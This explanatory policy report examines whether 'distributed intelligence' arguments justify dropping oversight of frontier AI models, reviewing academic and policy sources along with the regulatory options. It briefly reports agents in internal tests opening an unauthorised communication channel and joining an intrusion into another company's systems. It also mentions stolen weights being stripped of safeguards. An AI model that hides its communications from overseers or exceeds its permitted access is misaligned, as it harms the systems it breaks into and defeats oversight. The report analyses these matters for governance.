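# Distributed intelligence as an argument against oversight of frontier AI models

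## The argument and the oversight it opposes

Distributed intelligence is the idea that intelligence belongs to groups, institutions and networks rather than to any single mind or machine. In debates about AI policy, the idea is now used to describe AI itself as something that people, organisations, software and many AI programs produce together. Some writers conclude from this description (the distributed intelligence framing) that laws singling out individual models are out of date, because the intelligence does not sit in any one model. Others use the same description to argue for more safeguards than the rules now provide.

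The rules in dispute concern frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time and usually very expensive. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. "General-purpose" means that the same model can summarise a contract, write a program and answer a chemistry question. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed rules for such models and defined them as highly capable general models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They chose "could" because many of the checks they had in mind apply before anyone knows what a model can do.

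### From model to ecosystem

In everyday speech, people use "model" for a whole product, and so do some companies. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, found no settled boundary between a model and a system, and proposed one. They define a model as its trained parameters plus its architecture. The parameters, which include the model's "weights", are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the specification for computing with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that takes in input and delivers output, and the configuration that ties the parts together. So the standing instructions that a company gives its chatbot, and any database the chatbot searches, are not part of the model. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with OpenAI's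 GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window and web access.

Much of what surrounds a model is scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs it in a loop. A bare language model only receives text and returns text. The scaffold passes it a goal, carries out whatever action it proposes (such as a web search), feeds back the result and requests the next action. The combination is an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little human supervision. Several agents that divide work, exchange messages or trade with one another form a multi-agent system, in which they may also adapt to each other's behaviour. According to the patchwork AGI hypothesis, artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would first appear in a network of agents, none of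 which has it alone.

An invented example helps distinguish these terms. A start-up sells hospitals an assistant for ward staff. It pays a frontier company for access to a model instead of training its own. It then writes the instructions, adds a memory of each patient's stay and a search function for the hospital's records, and connects a drug-interaction checker from a third company. A hospital buys the assistant, and its ward nurses use it to prepare medication orders.

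"The model" is only the frontier company's trained parameters. The start-up never holds these; it sends text over the internet and gets text back. "The system" is the whole assistant, including the drug checker. The frontier company is the developer because it trains the model. A deployer is anyone who puts the model to work in a product or an organisation, so the start-up and the hospital are both deployers. "The ecosystem" is everyone and everything else that affects what happens to the patient, including the nurses and pharmacists, the maker of the checker, the cloud company whose machines run the software, and perhaps an insurer's AI agent from which the assistant requests approvals. Once the assistant and that agent start exchanging messages, they form a multi-agent system that nobody designed as a whole.

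If a patient then gets the wrong dose, it may be hard to say whose fault it was. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of many hands, the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome that many contributed to. Courts still have to decide who is responsible. In 2025 a court in Shanghai convicted the two developers of a chat app, AlienChat, of producing obscene material. According to Sun and colleagues, the court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because parts of the system they had built around the model had drawn out the behaviour.

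### What oversight consists of

Oversight of frontier AI models means outside checks on the models and the companies that make them. In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed a process for setting safety standards and a means of enforcing them, possibly including licences. They also proposed registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. Later proposals draw on much the same requirements.

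Testing is the most familiar form of oversight. Before release, evaluators try to find out whether a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. They use benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers look for ways around the model's safeguards as an attacker would. Developers do much of this testing themselves, and it counts as oversight only when somebody outside the company does it or checks it.

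Reporting duties require a developer to disclose how it manages risk and to notify the authorities of serious incidents. These duties can begin before training. Under a scheme in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), companies would notify the government before starting a frontier training run, and might eventually need a risk assessment or even approval first.

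Weight security is less obvious to an outsider. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can strip out the model's safeguards. Protecting it takes secure hardware, software and buildings, and some vetting of staff. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. Weight security doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer has published the weights. Anyone can download and run them, and nobody can recall them.

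Pre-release review gives someone other than the developer a say in whether a model is released and on what conditions. Liability applies after harm has occurred, and requires a developer that failed to take reasonable care to pay for it. A California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have written into law a duty to take reasonable care to avoid harms on the scale of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.

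Government oversight can range from disclosure, the mildest form, to a regime like the one for nuclear power plants, with site licences, continuous inspection and security clearances (Ball and Ramakrishnan, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, 2025). California, New York and Illinois have chosen transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers public bodies to verify the companies' claims (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, *Trust but Verify*, 2026). Congress may go further. Three federal bills would set up an evaluations regime and let the government block dangerous models, and one of the bills would also require approval before any release (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).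 California's newest proposals would add emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for the labs, the same journalists report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026).

Any such rule needs a trigger, a test for whom it binds. Model-based regulation depends on a property of the model, usually whether its training passed a compute threshold, a set amount of calculation (10^26 operations in the vetoed California bill). Use-based regulation depends on what people do with AI, and entity-based regulation depends on features of the company that builds it. In the hospital case, a model-based rule would cover the frontier company because of how it trained this particular model. A use-based rule would cover the start-up and the hospital because their assistant affects medical care. An entity-based rule would also cover the frontier company, but because it spends, say, more than $1 billion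 a year on AI research, regardless of which of its models the start-up bought.

### Four premises and an inference

Hardly anyone makes the whole argument against this oversight in one place. Assembled from its parts, it has four premises and one inference.

The collective premise is that intelligence, human and artificial, is by nature a property of groups. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) write that human intelligence is "already a collective property, not an individual one". On a hospital ward, for example, the night nurse, the pharmacist and the notes each hold only part of the ward's knowledge about a patient.

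The system premise is that AI capability and danger come more from the assembled system (models, tools, other agents and people) than from any one model. For example, a frontier model that can only discuss doses in a chat window becomes able to change them as soon as a start-up connects it to ordering software.

According to the dispersal premise, so many people can build advanced AI that no regulator can achieve much by overseeing a few of them. If a regulator held back a frontier company's model, a start-up would download an open-weight model of similar quality instead.

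The use premise is the claim that harm arises where people use AI, so duties belong to users and deployers. The patient came to harm because the hospital let an order go through without a pharmacist's check, so the duty to check was the hospital's. Lorica (2026) takes a similar position in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, and would by default govern AI applications through existing law, sector by sector.

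The argument depends on an inference, the unit step, that if the model is not the unit of intelligence, it should not be the unit of regulation. In the hospital example, the inference would be that because the competence belongs to the ward and its software together, the law should place no duties on the model by itself. Evans and colleagues come close to this inference when they warn that picturing AI as one giant mind leads to "policies aimed at preventing a technology that may never exist". But they also want AI systems that audit other AI systems, and institutions in which power checks power.

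The collective and system premises only describe AI, and they need the unit step to become a claim about regulation. The dispersal premise doesn't depend on that step, because someone who thinks the model is the right unit to regulate could still think it hopeless to oversee models that anybody can build. The use premise already contains a view about duty, introduced by the words "so that".

The premises are also independent. Someone can accept that intelligence is collective and deny that AI development is dispersed. No single engineer knows how to build a large jet engine, for example, yet only a handful of companies can build one. Someone can also regard a model as a complete mind in its own right and expect thousands of groups to own one soon. A person who locates all the capability in the model can still hold the use premise, just as someone can attribute a drug's power to its molecule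 and think its misuse lies in how it is prescribed. And a person who holds the system premise may worry most about the system a developer runs internally, before there is any customer to regulate.

Ball and Ramakrishnan hold one such mixed position. They think capability and risk increasingly come from scaffolding and computing power as well as the underlying models, which is close to the system premise. Yet they count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, and they doubt that users could detect dangerous properties a model acquired in training.

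### Three conclusions

A writer who calls the oversight of models "obsolete" may mean any of three things. The mildest is that such oversight is insufficient, and that regulators should keep it and add checks on systems, networks and institutions. Evaluators would still test the frontier model before release, and somebody would also test the finished assistant with the drug checker attached. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) reasons this way about AI agents. It finds that responsibility for managing their risks is spread across developers, deployers, cloud providers and open-source projects, concludes that no single actor can make agents safe, and sets out ten principles for managing the risks.

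The argument could also mean that oversight has the wrong target. The duties may remain as heavy but apply to something else. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply them mainly to the large companies at the frontier, so the company behind the hospital's assistant could still owe disclosures and precautions, without any legal dispute over what counts as a new model. Other possible targets are the assembled system and the network of agents.

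The writer may instead mean that lawmakers should drop oversight of frontier models. The frontier company would then have only the duties of any supplier, and the patient's protection would come from the start-up, the hospital and the general law that binds them both. This is the only one of the three conclusions that removes duties without replacing them.

### What would count as evidence

This report uses texts to identify who claims what, starting with academic work and then turning to policy submissions and industry essays. It checks whether the claims are true against experiments, then measurements of the industry, then incident reports and observations of agent networks, and finally the laws.

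To test the collective premise, psychologists can study whether a group's performance depends on something beyond its members' abilities, and computer scientists can study whether a model reasons better when its reasoning takes the form of a debate. But part of the premise is a choice of words, and no experiment can settle whether a hospital is intelligent or only has intelligent people in it.

The system premise is easier to test experimentally. Researchers can vary the scaffold while holding the model fixed, then vary the model while holding the scaffold fixed, and see which change affects the results more. They can also test whether a bare model's answers to questions predict how an agent built on that model will behave. The assumption that they do is called scaffold-generalization. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) presents it as strong and unsubstantiated,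 partly because a model inside a scaffold receives longer and more complicated inputs than a model filling in a questionnaire.

Dispersal can mostly be measured by how many organisations train frontier models, what training costs them, who owns the computing power and how long open-weight models take to catch up.

Incident reports can help test the use premise if they are detailed enough to show where a failure began and who could have stopped it. A series of accidents that only the hospital could have foreseen would support the premise, while harm that occurs before any customer is involved, such as the theft of weights or an accident on the developer's own network, would count against it.

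The unit step is a claim about how law ought to work, so it cannot be measured. The closest thing to a test is to look at what existing laws attach their duties to, and then ask who would hold each duty (testing, reporting, security and the rest) if the model were no longer a legal target.

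## Academic theory: intelligence as a property of groups

The academic text closest to the whole argument is an essay by Evans and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026. All three authors list Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team among their affiliations, along with universities and research institutes. Google trains frontier models, so the disputed rules would apply to it. This is a reason to read the essay's remarks on policy closely, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

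### From social history to societies of agents

The essay argues against the old forecast of an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine more intelligent than any person could design a still better one, and the resulting explosion would leave people far behind. In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted superhuman machines within thirty years and called the moment of runaway change the Singularity. The political scientist Henry Farrell recounts both predictions in *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) and counts such speculation as part of the origin story of today's AI companies.

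Evans and colleagues also expect an intelligence explosion, but they think it will happen in a society rather than a single mind. They argue that earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of collective thinking, while individual brains stayed much the same. Primates' intelligence grew with the size of their groups. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then moved knowledge into institutions that could plan further ahead than any member. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not know what they did for the economy as a whole, and in that sense the accounting system was more intelligent than the scribe.

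They argue that AI continues this history because companies train language models on what people have written to and for one another, which makes the parameters a compressed record of social exchange. They add that some models reason better when their written-out reasoning takes the form of an internal debate, or "society of thought", which they studied in separate experiments.

They then predict that, if intelligence is social, more powerful AI will come from composing richer societies of people and agents, and nobody needs to build one colossal oracle. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy a subtask and merge the results, and a copy that got stuck could do the same. They imagine eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions of agents, and eventually trillions. This prediction is the basis for their warning about policies that aim to prevent a single giant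 mind.

The history is plausible, but it leaves out the members of the groups. Human groups invented writing and law and baboon troops did not, so something about individual humans mattered as well. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), which Evans co-wrote, made this point a year earlier. It held that such technologies would have no effect without the capacity of individuals to observe the world, revise their beliefs and invent new goals. If the same is true of agents, a more capable model raises the limit on what any group built from it can do.

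The prediction has a different weakness, which is that an agent's copies normally run on the same model. Such a society may have a million members, but one company trained them all, and they all share any flaw from that training. The internal debate is an even clearer case, since the whole "society" is inside one model's output. Organising the computation as a society doesn't change who trained the model or who can alter it.

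It is also unclear how many of today's multi-agent systems count as societies. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions: each agent must pursue its own objective, the agents must be subject to shared rules, they must make their own decisions, and a large population of them must keep interacting over time. A team of coding agents in which one plans, one writes and one reviews fails the first condition because all three serve only the team's goal, so the smallest unit that acts independently is the whole team. Automated trading programs fail the third, and Lee and colleagues say that any society there consists of the firms that run the programs. They conclude that no valid AI agent society exists yet. Until one does, a lawyer will usually be able to identify a company behind a supposed society of agents.

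Evans and colleagues warn about policy but don't say which policies they mean. They may object only to bans or pauses meant to stop superintelligence from ever arriving, or they may object to any rule that singles out frontier models. Only the broader objection amounts to the unit step, but the narrower one fits their words better. A duty to report incidents or to protect model weights from theft doesn't prevent any technology from existing. It applies to models that companies have already built, whether or not a single giant mind ever follows.

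### Institutions for agents

Evans and colleagues ask for a good deal of new oversight. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend, and they consider reinforcement learning from human feedback the dominant method. In this method, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment" instead, in which agents fill roles with known rules. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury may do, whoever fills those roles.

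Governments would also need their own AI systems to check the systems used by companies and other branches of government. For example, a labour department's system might audit an employer's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's system might examine whether an agency's risk scores meet constitutional standards. Without such tools, they write, a securities regulator would be relying on business graduates with spreadsheets to fight collusion by AI-assisted traders. People would keep roles throughout. The principle, taken from the American founders, is that "no single concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself."

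That principle applies to more than networks of agents. A frontier company that tests its own model and decides alone whether to release it is regulating itself, so anyone who accepts the principle has a reason to want outside checks on the company. Evans and colleagues never ask lawmakers to remove any such checks. Of the three possible meanings of "obsolete", their text supports "insufficient" and perhaps "aimed at the wrong target", but it doesn't support dropping the duties.

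Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, develops seven principles for institutions of agents and warns that agents which look independent may share an underlying model and therefore its systematic errors. If ten AI auditors built on the same model approve a hiring algorithm, the tenth approval may add almost nothing to the first. Törnberg would choose reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and record their judgements before they see one another's. Agents are also easy to copy and replace, so a bad reputation or a sanction may do little to deter them. Accountability therefore has to rest on identifiable people or organisations, backed by records of what each agent did and which model it ran on. Institutional alignment thus depends on information about individual models, because a regulator cannot tell whether two auditors are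 independent without knowing which models they run on. The developer is the obvious party to confirm this.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) takes up the call for institutional alignment and adds an argument from game theory. When many parties respond to what the others do, they can settle into several different stable patterns, and nothing guarantees that their separate choices will produce a good result for the group. On this view, intelligence needs more deliberate design as it becomes more distributed.

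### Models as social technologies

Another group of scholars reaches a collective view of AI by denying that models are minds. Farrell and colleagues class large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, as tools that let people use what others know. A market price compresses a vast amount of information about production and demand into one number, losing most of the detail. A language model compresses text in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

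*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, restates the thesis more sharply. It says that treating large models as self-motivated agents in the making is a category error. Farrell and Shalizi would rather ask what each compression discards and who loses by it. Their best example comes from nineteenth-century Chicago, where traders sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade. Farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the grading looked like a technical matter.

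Evans co-wrote both *Science* papers, which are in tension. The 2025 paper argues that large models should not be seen primarily as intelligent agents, while the 2026 essay predicts that most of the socially intelligent minds in the next intelligence explosion will be non-biological. The two can be partly reconciled, since the 2025 paper is about models and the 2026 essay is mostly about agents. Farrell and colleagues compare large models to older information tools such as library card catalogues. That comparison now looks strained for agents, which can do things that catalogues can't. According to Törnberg, in July 2026 about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate and began dividing up tasks, and about 700 of them took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Farrell and colleagues did allow that future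 systems might be more like agents, and that how to handle them would then be a separate question.

Farrell and colleagues think the story of superintelligent agents distracts from real problems. A legislator who agreed might well lose interest in rules about catastrophic risk, but Farrell and colleagues don't ask for fewer rules. They point out that earlier social technologies needed further institutions to temper them, such as libel law and peer review for print, and deposit insurance and the Securities and Exchange Commission for finance. Those institutions came about only because people worked hard for them. Farrell and colleagues also worry that the "centralized ownership" of large models could let the owners take most of the gains. Even if a model contains the knowledge of millions of people, it can belong to one company, which a regulator can easily find.

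The example of the Chicago farmers suggests an argument for disclosure by developers, though Farrell and Shalizi don't make it. People harmed by a compression often can't see how it was done. A language model's compression happens during training, so the company that trained the model holds whatever evidence exists.

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, made a similar comparison before ChatGPT existed. Danzig (2022), in *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, treats all three as artificial intelligences. Each takes in narrow inputs (bits, entries on forms, prices), finds patterns in them and produces decisions that no individual could have reached alone. He says the challenge is to manage the ecosystem that the three form together, and that it is a mistake to look at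 machines in isolation.

This is the full distributed intelligence framing, and Danzig uses it to predict more regulation. People first welcomed markets and bureaucracies as neutral and efficient. Then failures exposed the values and risks built into them, and governments brought in auditors, inspectors and judges. Danzig expects machine intelligence to follow the same course, but faster, and complains that investment in developing the technology far exceeds investment in training the people who will regulate it.

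Danzig doubts that better testing alone will control machines that keep changing. He suggests treating them like junior officials, whom an agency trains, tests and certifies, then keeps on probation and audits. The comparison is useful for the unit step because a government agency is highly collective but still examines its recruits one at a time.

### Hayek, Hutchins and Chollet

These writers draw on an older literature, whose best-known text is Friedrich Hayek's essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society" (1945). Hayek argued that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, much of it local and short-lived, and that no central planner could collect it. Prices let people coordinate without anyone collecting it. A manufacturer who sees the price of tin rise will use less tin, and doesn't need to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for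 the metal.

Hayek's essay gives regulators a reason to be modest about what they can know, but it is an argument against central economic planning and has little to do with whether a particular firm should have safety duties. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek had accepted that a government may ban certain poisons, or require precautions in their use, without harming competition.

For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), Edwin Hutchins observed the navigation team of a US Navy ship. Sailors on either side of the ship took bearings on landmarks, another recorded them, and a plotter drew the lines on a chart to find where they crossed. The team's members, instruments and charts together computed the ship's position, which Hutchins called distributed cognition. His study is among the best demonstrations of the collective premise. But one faulty part could still put the ship at risk. When the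 gyrocompass failed on the way into harbour, the whole team struggled and had to improvise a new way of working.

François Chollet, an AI researcher known for the programming library Keras, used the same idea to argue against Good's forecast in the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" (2017). *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes a summary in which Chollet holds that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain, in civilisation, and that our surroundings limit us more than our brains do. Mind Matters (2018) quotes the argument from experience that billions of human brains have come and gone, and none has designed an intelligence greater than its own. Civilisation as a whole does improve itself, but it has done so for a long time without an intelligence explosion.

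The argument is evidence against a lone machine that rewrites itself in an afternoon. It is much weaker evidence against a million copies of a good model working together with laboratories and money, because they would be a small civilisation of their own and could work far faster than ours. Chollet thus shares a premise with Evans and colleagues but disagrees with their forecast. He infers that there will be no intelligence explosion, while they say that one has already begun. Because the premise is compatible with both forecasts, a legislator can't use it to judge how much danger to expect.

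### From the unit of intelligence to the unit of regulation

Even if intelligence is a property of groups, it takes a further argument to conclude that the law should not regulate models.

Regulation in other industries suggests that, even if intelligence is a property of groups, this doesn't justify exempting frontier AI models from oversight. Pilots, mechanics, air traffic controllers and weather forecasters together make flight safe, but the US Federal Aviation Administration still approves each aircraft design before airlines may fly it. A medicine's effect on a patient depends on the doctor who prescribes it, the pharmacist and the patient's other medicines, but the Food and Drug Administration still reviews each new drug before a company may sell it.

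Banking is the most instructive case because the danger is collective. In 2008, banks that had each looked sound got into trouble together. Regulators responded by adding checks on the financial system as a whole and making the largest and most interconnected banks hold extra capital, while continuing to supervise individual banks. Danzig gives an example with even more layers, each of them collective and each with someone accountable for it. The New York Stock Exchange is a market that one company manages and other companies compete on, overseen by a federal regulator.

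The inference therefore fails without a further premise. The obvious candidate is that the law should place duties only on whatever possesses the intelligence or the danger in question. The conclusion then follows, but the same principle would also end the approval of aircraft designs. It would free pilots and nurses from their duties too, since their competence depends on others as much as a model's does, and that contradicts the use premise, which places the duties on users. It would not free frontier companies, because a frontier company is a large group of people and machines and so qualifies as a unit of intelligence if anything does.

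The phrase "unit of regulation" adds to the confusion because it can mean what triggers a rule, what an evaluator tests or who must obey. A model can trigger a rule or be tested, but the company that trained it has the legal duties. A discovery about where intelligence resides might change what evaluators should test, but it doesn't directly affect whether a company must report an accident.

The argument would be stronger with the more modest premise that regulators would never learn enough about the systems people will build from a model, or change those systems enough, by checking the model alone to justify the burden. Combined with the ordinary principle that a legal duty should do some good, this premise implies that lawmakers should not regulate models. This version of the argument is valid, and its new premise could turn out to be true. But that premise is an empirical claim, a strong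 form of the system premise, and does not concern the nature of intelligence.

A defender of the unit step should therefore argue for this premise, and can make a serious case. An aircraft design comes with limits on how it may be flown, and a drug comes with a list of conditions it treats. Testing the part predicts how the whole will behave because the use is largely fixed in advance. By contrast, a general-purpose model has no fixed use. The week after an evaluation ends, a start-up may give the model new tools and a memory and run it alongside forty other agents.

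Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, sums up this reply as "Alignment does not compose." Agents that each behave well can form a group that behaves badly, and a well-behaved group can still do damage when it interacts with human institutions and competitors. Großmann cites a comparison by Shen and colleagues, who built organisations of agents from models trained to follow a written set of ethical principles. The organisations met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of the studies he cites first established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned, so they don't prove his claim, but they do make it hard to rely on a model's good test results once it works with other agents.

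*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes a legal version of the same complaint. It criticises the European Union's AI Act for "artifact-centric" governance, which regulates technical components even though agents' behaviour depends on the tools, permissions and interfaces people give them. The Act identifies the riskiest models largely by compute thresholds, which take none of these into account. The defender can add that a certificate may do harm if it leads a hospital to skip its own checks. Reassuring reports on individual banks similarly contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

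This is a good argument against relying on model tests alone, but a weaker one for giving them up. A good test result may reveal little about the safety of a larger system, but a bad one is still informative, because a dangerous model often makes the systems that use it dangerous too. If a model on its own can already guide a novice through making a pathogen, every system built on it starts out with that ability, and each builder has to find a way to block it.

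Großmann doesn't draw the defender's conclusion either. He calls alignment "an important form of risk control", and wants people who deploy agents, enable their actions or provide them with resources to remain identifiable and accountable. A frontier developer could easily fit the last two descriptions. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise proposes complementing developers' duties with duties for companies whose systems can do much more than the underlying model, such as the maker of an unusually capable coding agent. Those companies would run their own evaluations, and developers would tell them what the model-level tests did and did not cover. The paper acknowledges that the relevant companies are hard to find among so many. Frontier developers are few and already known, so a regulator who switched entirely to overseeing systems would have a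 longer list of companies to oversee, and no one has yet compiled it.

The defender's premise also has to hold separately for each duty. It is most plausible for testing, since a finished agent may differ greatly from the bare model. It gives almost no reason to oppose weight security, because a thief who copies the weights can build a scaffold, or a society of agents, around them.

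## Academic theory: one premise, opposite policies

Scholars who agree that AI is an ecosystem disagree about whether anyone should oversee it. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks attempts to govern AI as such are misconceived. A group at Google DeepMind, a frontier AI laboratory, concludes that every agent needs its own safety checks and that networks of agents need further oversight. They disagree mostly about points of control, places in the ecosystem where a duty on a few identifiable companies would make a real difference. Mueller thinks control over AI would have to extend to the whole ecosystem, while the DeepMind group thinks people can build points of control into it.

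### AI as distributed computing

Mueller (2024) argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* that AI governance "is just digital governance" and that "AI" does not name anything a government could govern. He describes what people call AI as a worldwide digital ecosystem of computing devices, networks, digitised data and software. A chatbot, for example, needs chips to run on, a network to carry questions and answers, text to learn from and programs that do the learning. Mueller also argues that people have known since the 1940s that computers might learn, that "intelligent" applications improved as all four components did, and that every problem now blamed on AI came up earlier with the internet or other kinds of computing.

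According to the abstract of "It's just distributed computing" (2025), reprinted by The Living Library, Mueller matches five recent proposals for governing AI to the four components and finds that real authority over AI capabilities would require control of all of them. Governing AI would then mean "total control of distributed computing". He prefers rules for specific applications of machine learning, which he considers freer, less centralised and more effective. For example, lending law might cover a bank's credit-scoring program, and medical law might cover a hospital's AI assistant.

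This reasoning resembles the unit step. If AI is the whole ecosystem, then regulating AI means regulating the whole ecosystem, which no government can do. Whether this conclusion follows depends on what the regulator wants to achieve.

Mueller is largely right about a worldwide pause in AI development. A pause fails if one capable laboratory carries on, so somebody would have to know where the chips are and what people run on them, in countries that don't trust one another. Mueller's research group, the Internet Governance Project, quoted his article on this point in June 2026, after Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said the world should have the option of a pause. In the quoted passage, Mueller argues that each state would have a strong incentive to defect and that the others couldn't force a powerful state to comply. A pause that did work would involve "systematic surveillance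 and control of [information and communication technology] capabilities worldwide".

Most of the duties in dispute are much smaller than a pause. Duties to report serious incidents, protect model weights or let outsiders test a model apply to companies within the regulator's jurisdiction and concern software and data those companies already hold, so the regulator doesn't need authority over chip factories, the internet or other people's computers. The same Internet Governance Project post describes an arrangement of this kind under a US executive order, which told federal agencies to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models can give the government confidential access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The programme is voluntary, and making it compulsory would take a statute and penalties for a handful of firms.

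In a second case, which required no government action, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) recounts how Anthropic gave access to twelve partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic alone decided who could use the model, without controlling anyone else's chips or networks. A government that wanted a say in the decision would have had to deal with only one company.

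The same essay gives Mueller's side a better reply, which is that such an arrangement lasts only while the capability is scarce. Anthropic expected others to match the model within six to eighteen months, and the essay says that restricted access "becomes untenable" once they do. The capability has begun to spread. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had taken over its most difficult simulated company network, with the models' safeguards switched off and no defenders active. In April, Mythos Preview had only just beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network. But OpenAI is also a frontier developer, so a rule for frontier developers would cover it too. Such a rule would fail only if the capability reached people whom no regulator can find or bind. So Mueller's case against modest developer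 duties depends mainly on the dispersal premise and very little on the four components.

Mueller's complaint about the word "AI" matters even less here, because a rule that applies above 10^26 training operations works whether or not "AI" is a scientific term. The complaint also raises a problem for his own alternative, regulating applications. If they are as numerous, diverse and hard to distinguish from ordinary computing as he says, regulators will have a great deal to keep track of. He could answer that lending and medical regulators already exist and know their fields. Even so, Ball and Ramakrishnan warn in their Carnegie Endowment paper on regulating companies that rules on use can be more onerous than rules on models, because the cost of compliance discourages customers from using AI at all.

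Applied strictly, Mueller's approach would impose duties on a frontier company for the applications it sells, such as a chatbot, but not for training a powerful model.

### How long compute governance can last

Compute governance means controlling or monitoring the computing power that AI developers use. Roman Leventov, an independent researcher and founding member of a consortium that wants to build a decentralised system for collective decision-making, argued in a forum post that compute governance won't last. He conjectures that developers could reach AGI by combining about five types of neural-network building block, a few dozen classical algorithms and a dozen or two tools, such as a physics simulator and a theorem prover. For some tasks, the algorithms and tools need far less computing power than a neural network. If intelligence comes from a fast-changing collection of such parts,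 he reasons, restricting compute won't contain it for long.

The argument's weak step is the inference that a system built from many components needs little compute. Leventov's own design still includes large neural networks, and he expects developers to keep the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, because they have invested so much in it. A theorem prover is free to download, but someone who has only the prover lacks the model needed to choose what to prove. Components that need little compute weaken compute governance only if they replace most of what the large networks do.

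Leventov also still sees a role for governance. He suggests controlling access to training data, one of Mueller's four components, though he admits he has no concrete mechanism for this. He therefore shares Mueller's picture of AI but still hopes that controlling a single component might be enough.

*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* raises the possibility of a more direct threat to compute governance, in which developers train a model across several data centres. Dividing the work doesn't reduce the number of operations, so a company above the legal threshold stays above it. But the run becomes harder to detect from outside, so the regulator has to rely more on what the company reports.

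Whether a company runs the training matters more than how many sites are involved. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) recommends that policymakers distinguish between distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates work at several sites, and decentralised training, in which participants pool their machines under a shared protocol and nobody is in charge. Gensyn and Prime Intellect, two start-ups working on these methods, had raised $43 million and $20 million respectively, far less than it costs to develop a single leading system.

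If decentralised training reached the frontier, Mueller's claim would become much more plausible. There would be no developer to regulate, so a government that wanted to impose duties would have to impose them on the owners of the chips, the operators of the networks and the people who maintain the shared software. Frontier training in mid-2025 was far from decentralised. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes it as dependent on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure" and counts this as an advantage for regulators.

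### Safety outside the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply a version of the system premise to safety. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), they argue that with few exceptions nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A phishing email may look like any other email that mentions a deadline and asks the reader to click on a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails at all.

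They find the same pattern in biology, where most of the questions a bioterrorist would ask are ordinary questions about laboratory work. A model that could never help a bioterrorist could therefore hardly help a biologist. They conclude that the main defences have to be outside the model, such as spam filters, browsers that block known malicious sites, and checks on people who order dangerous materials.

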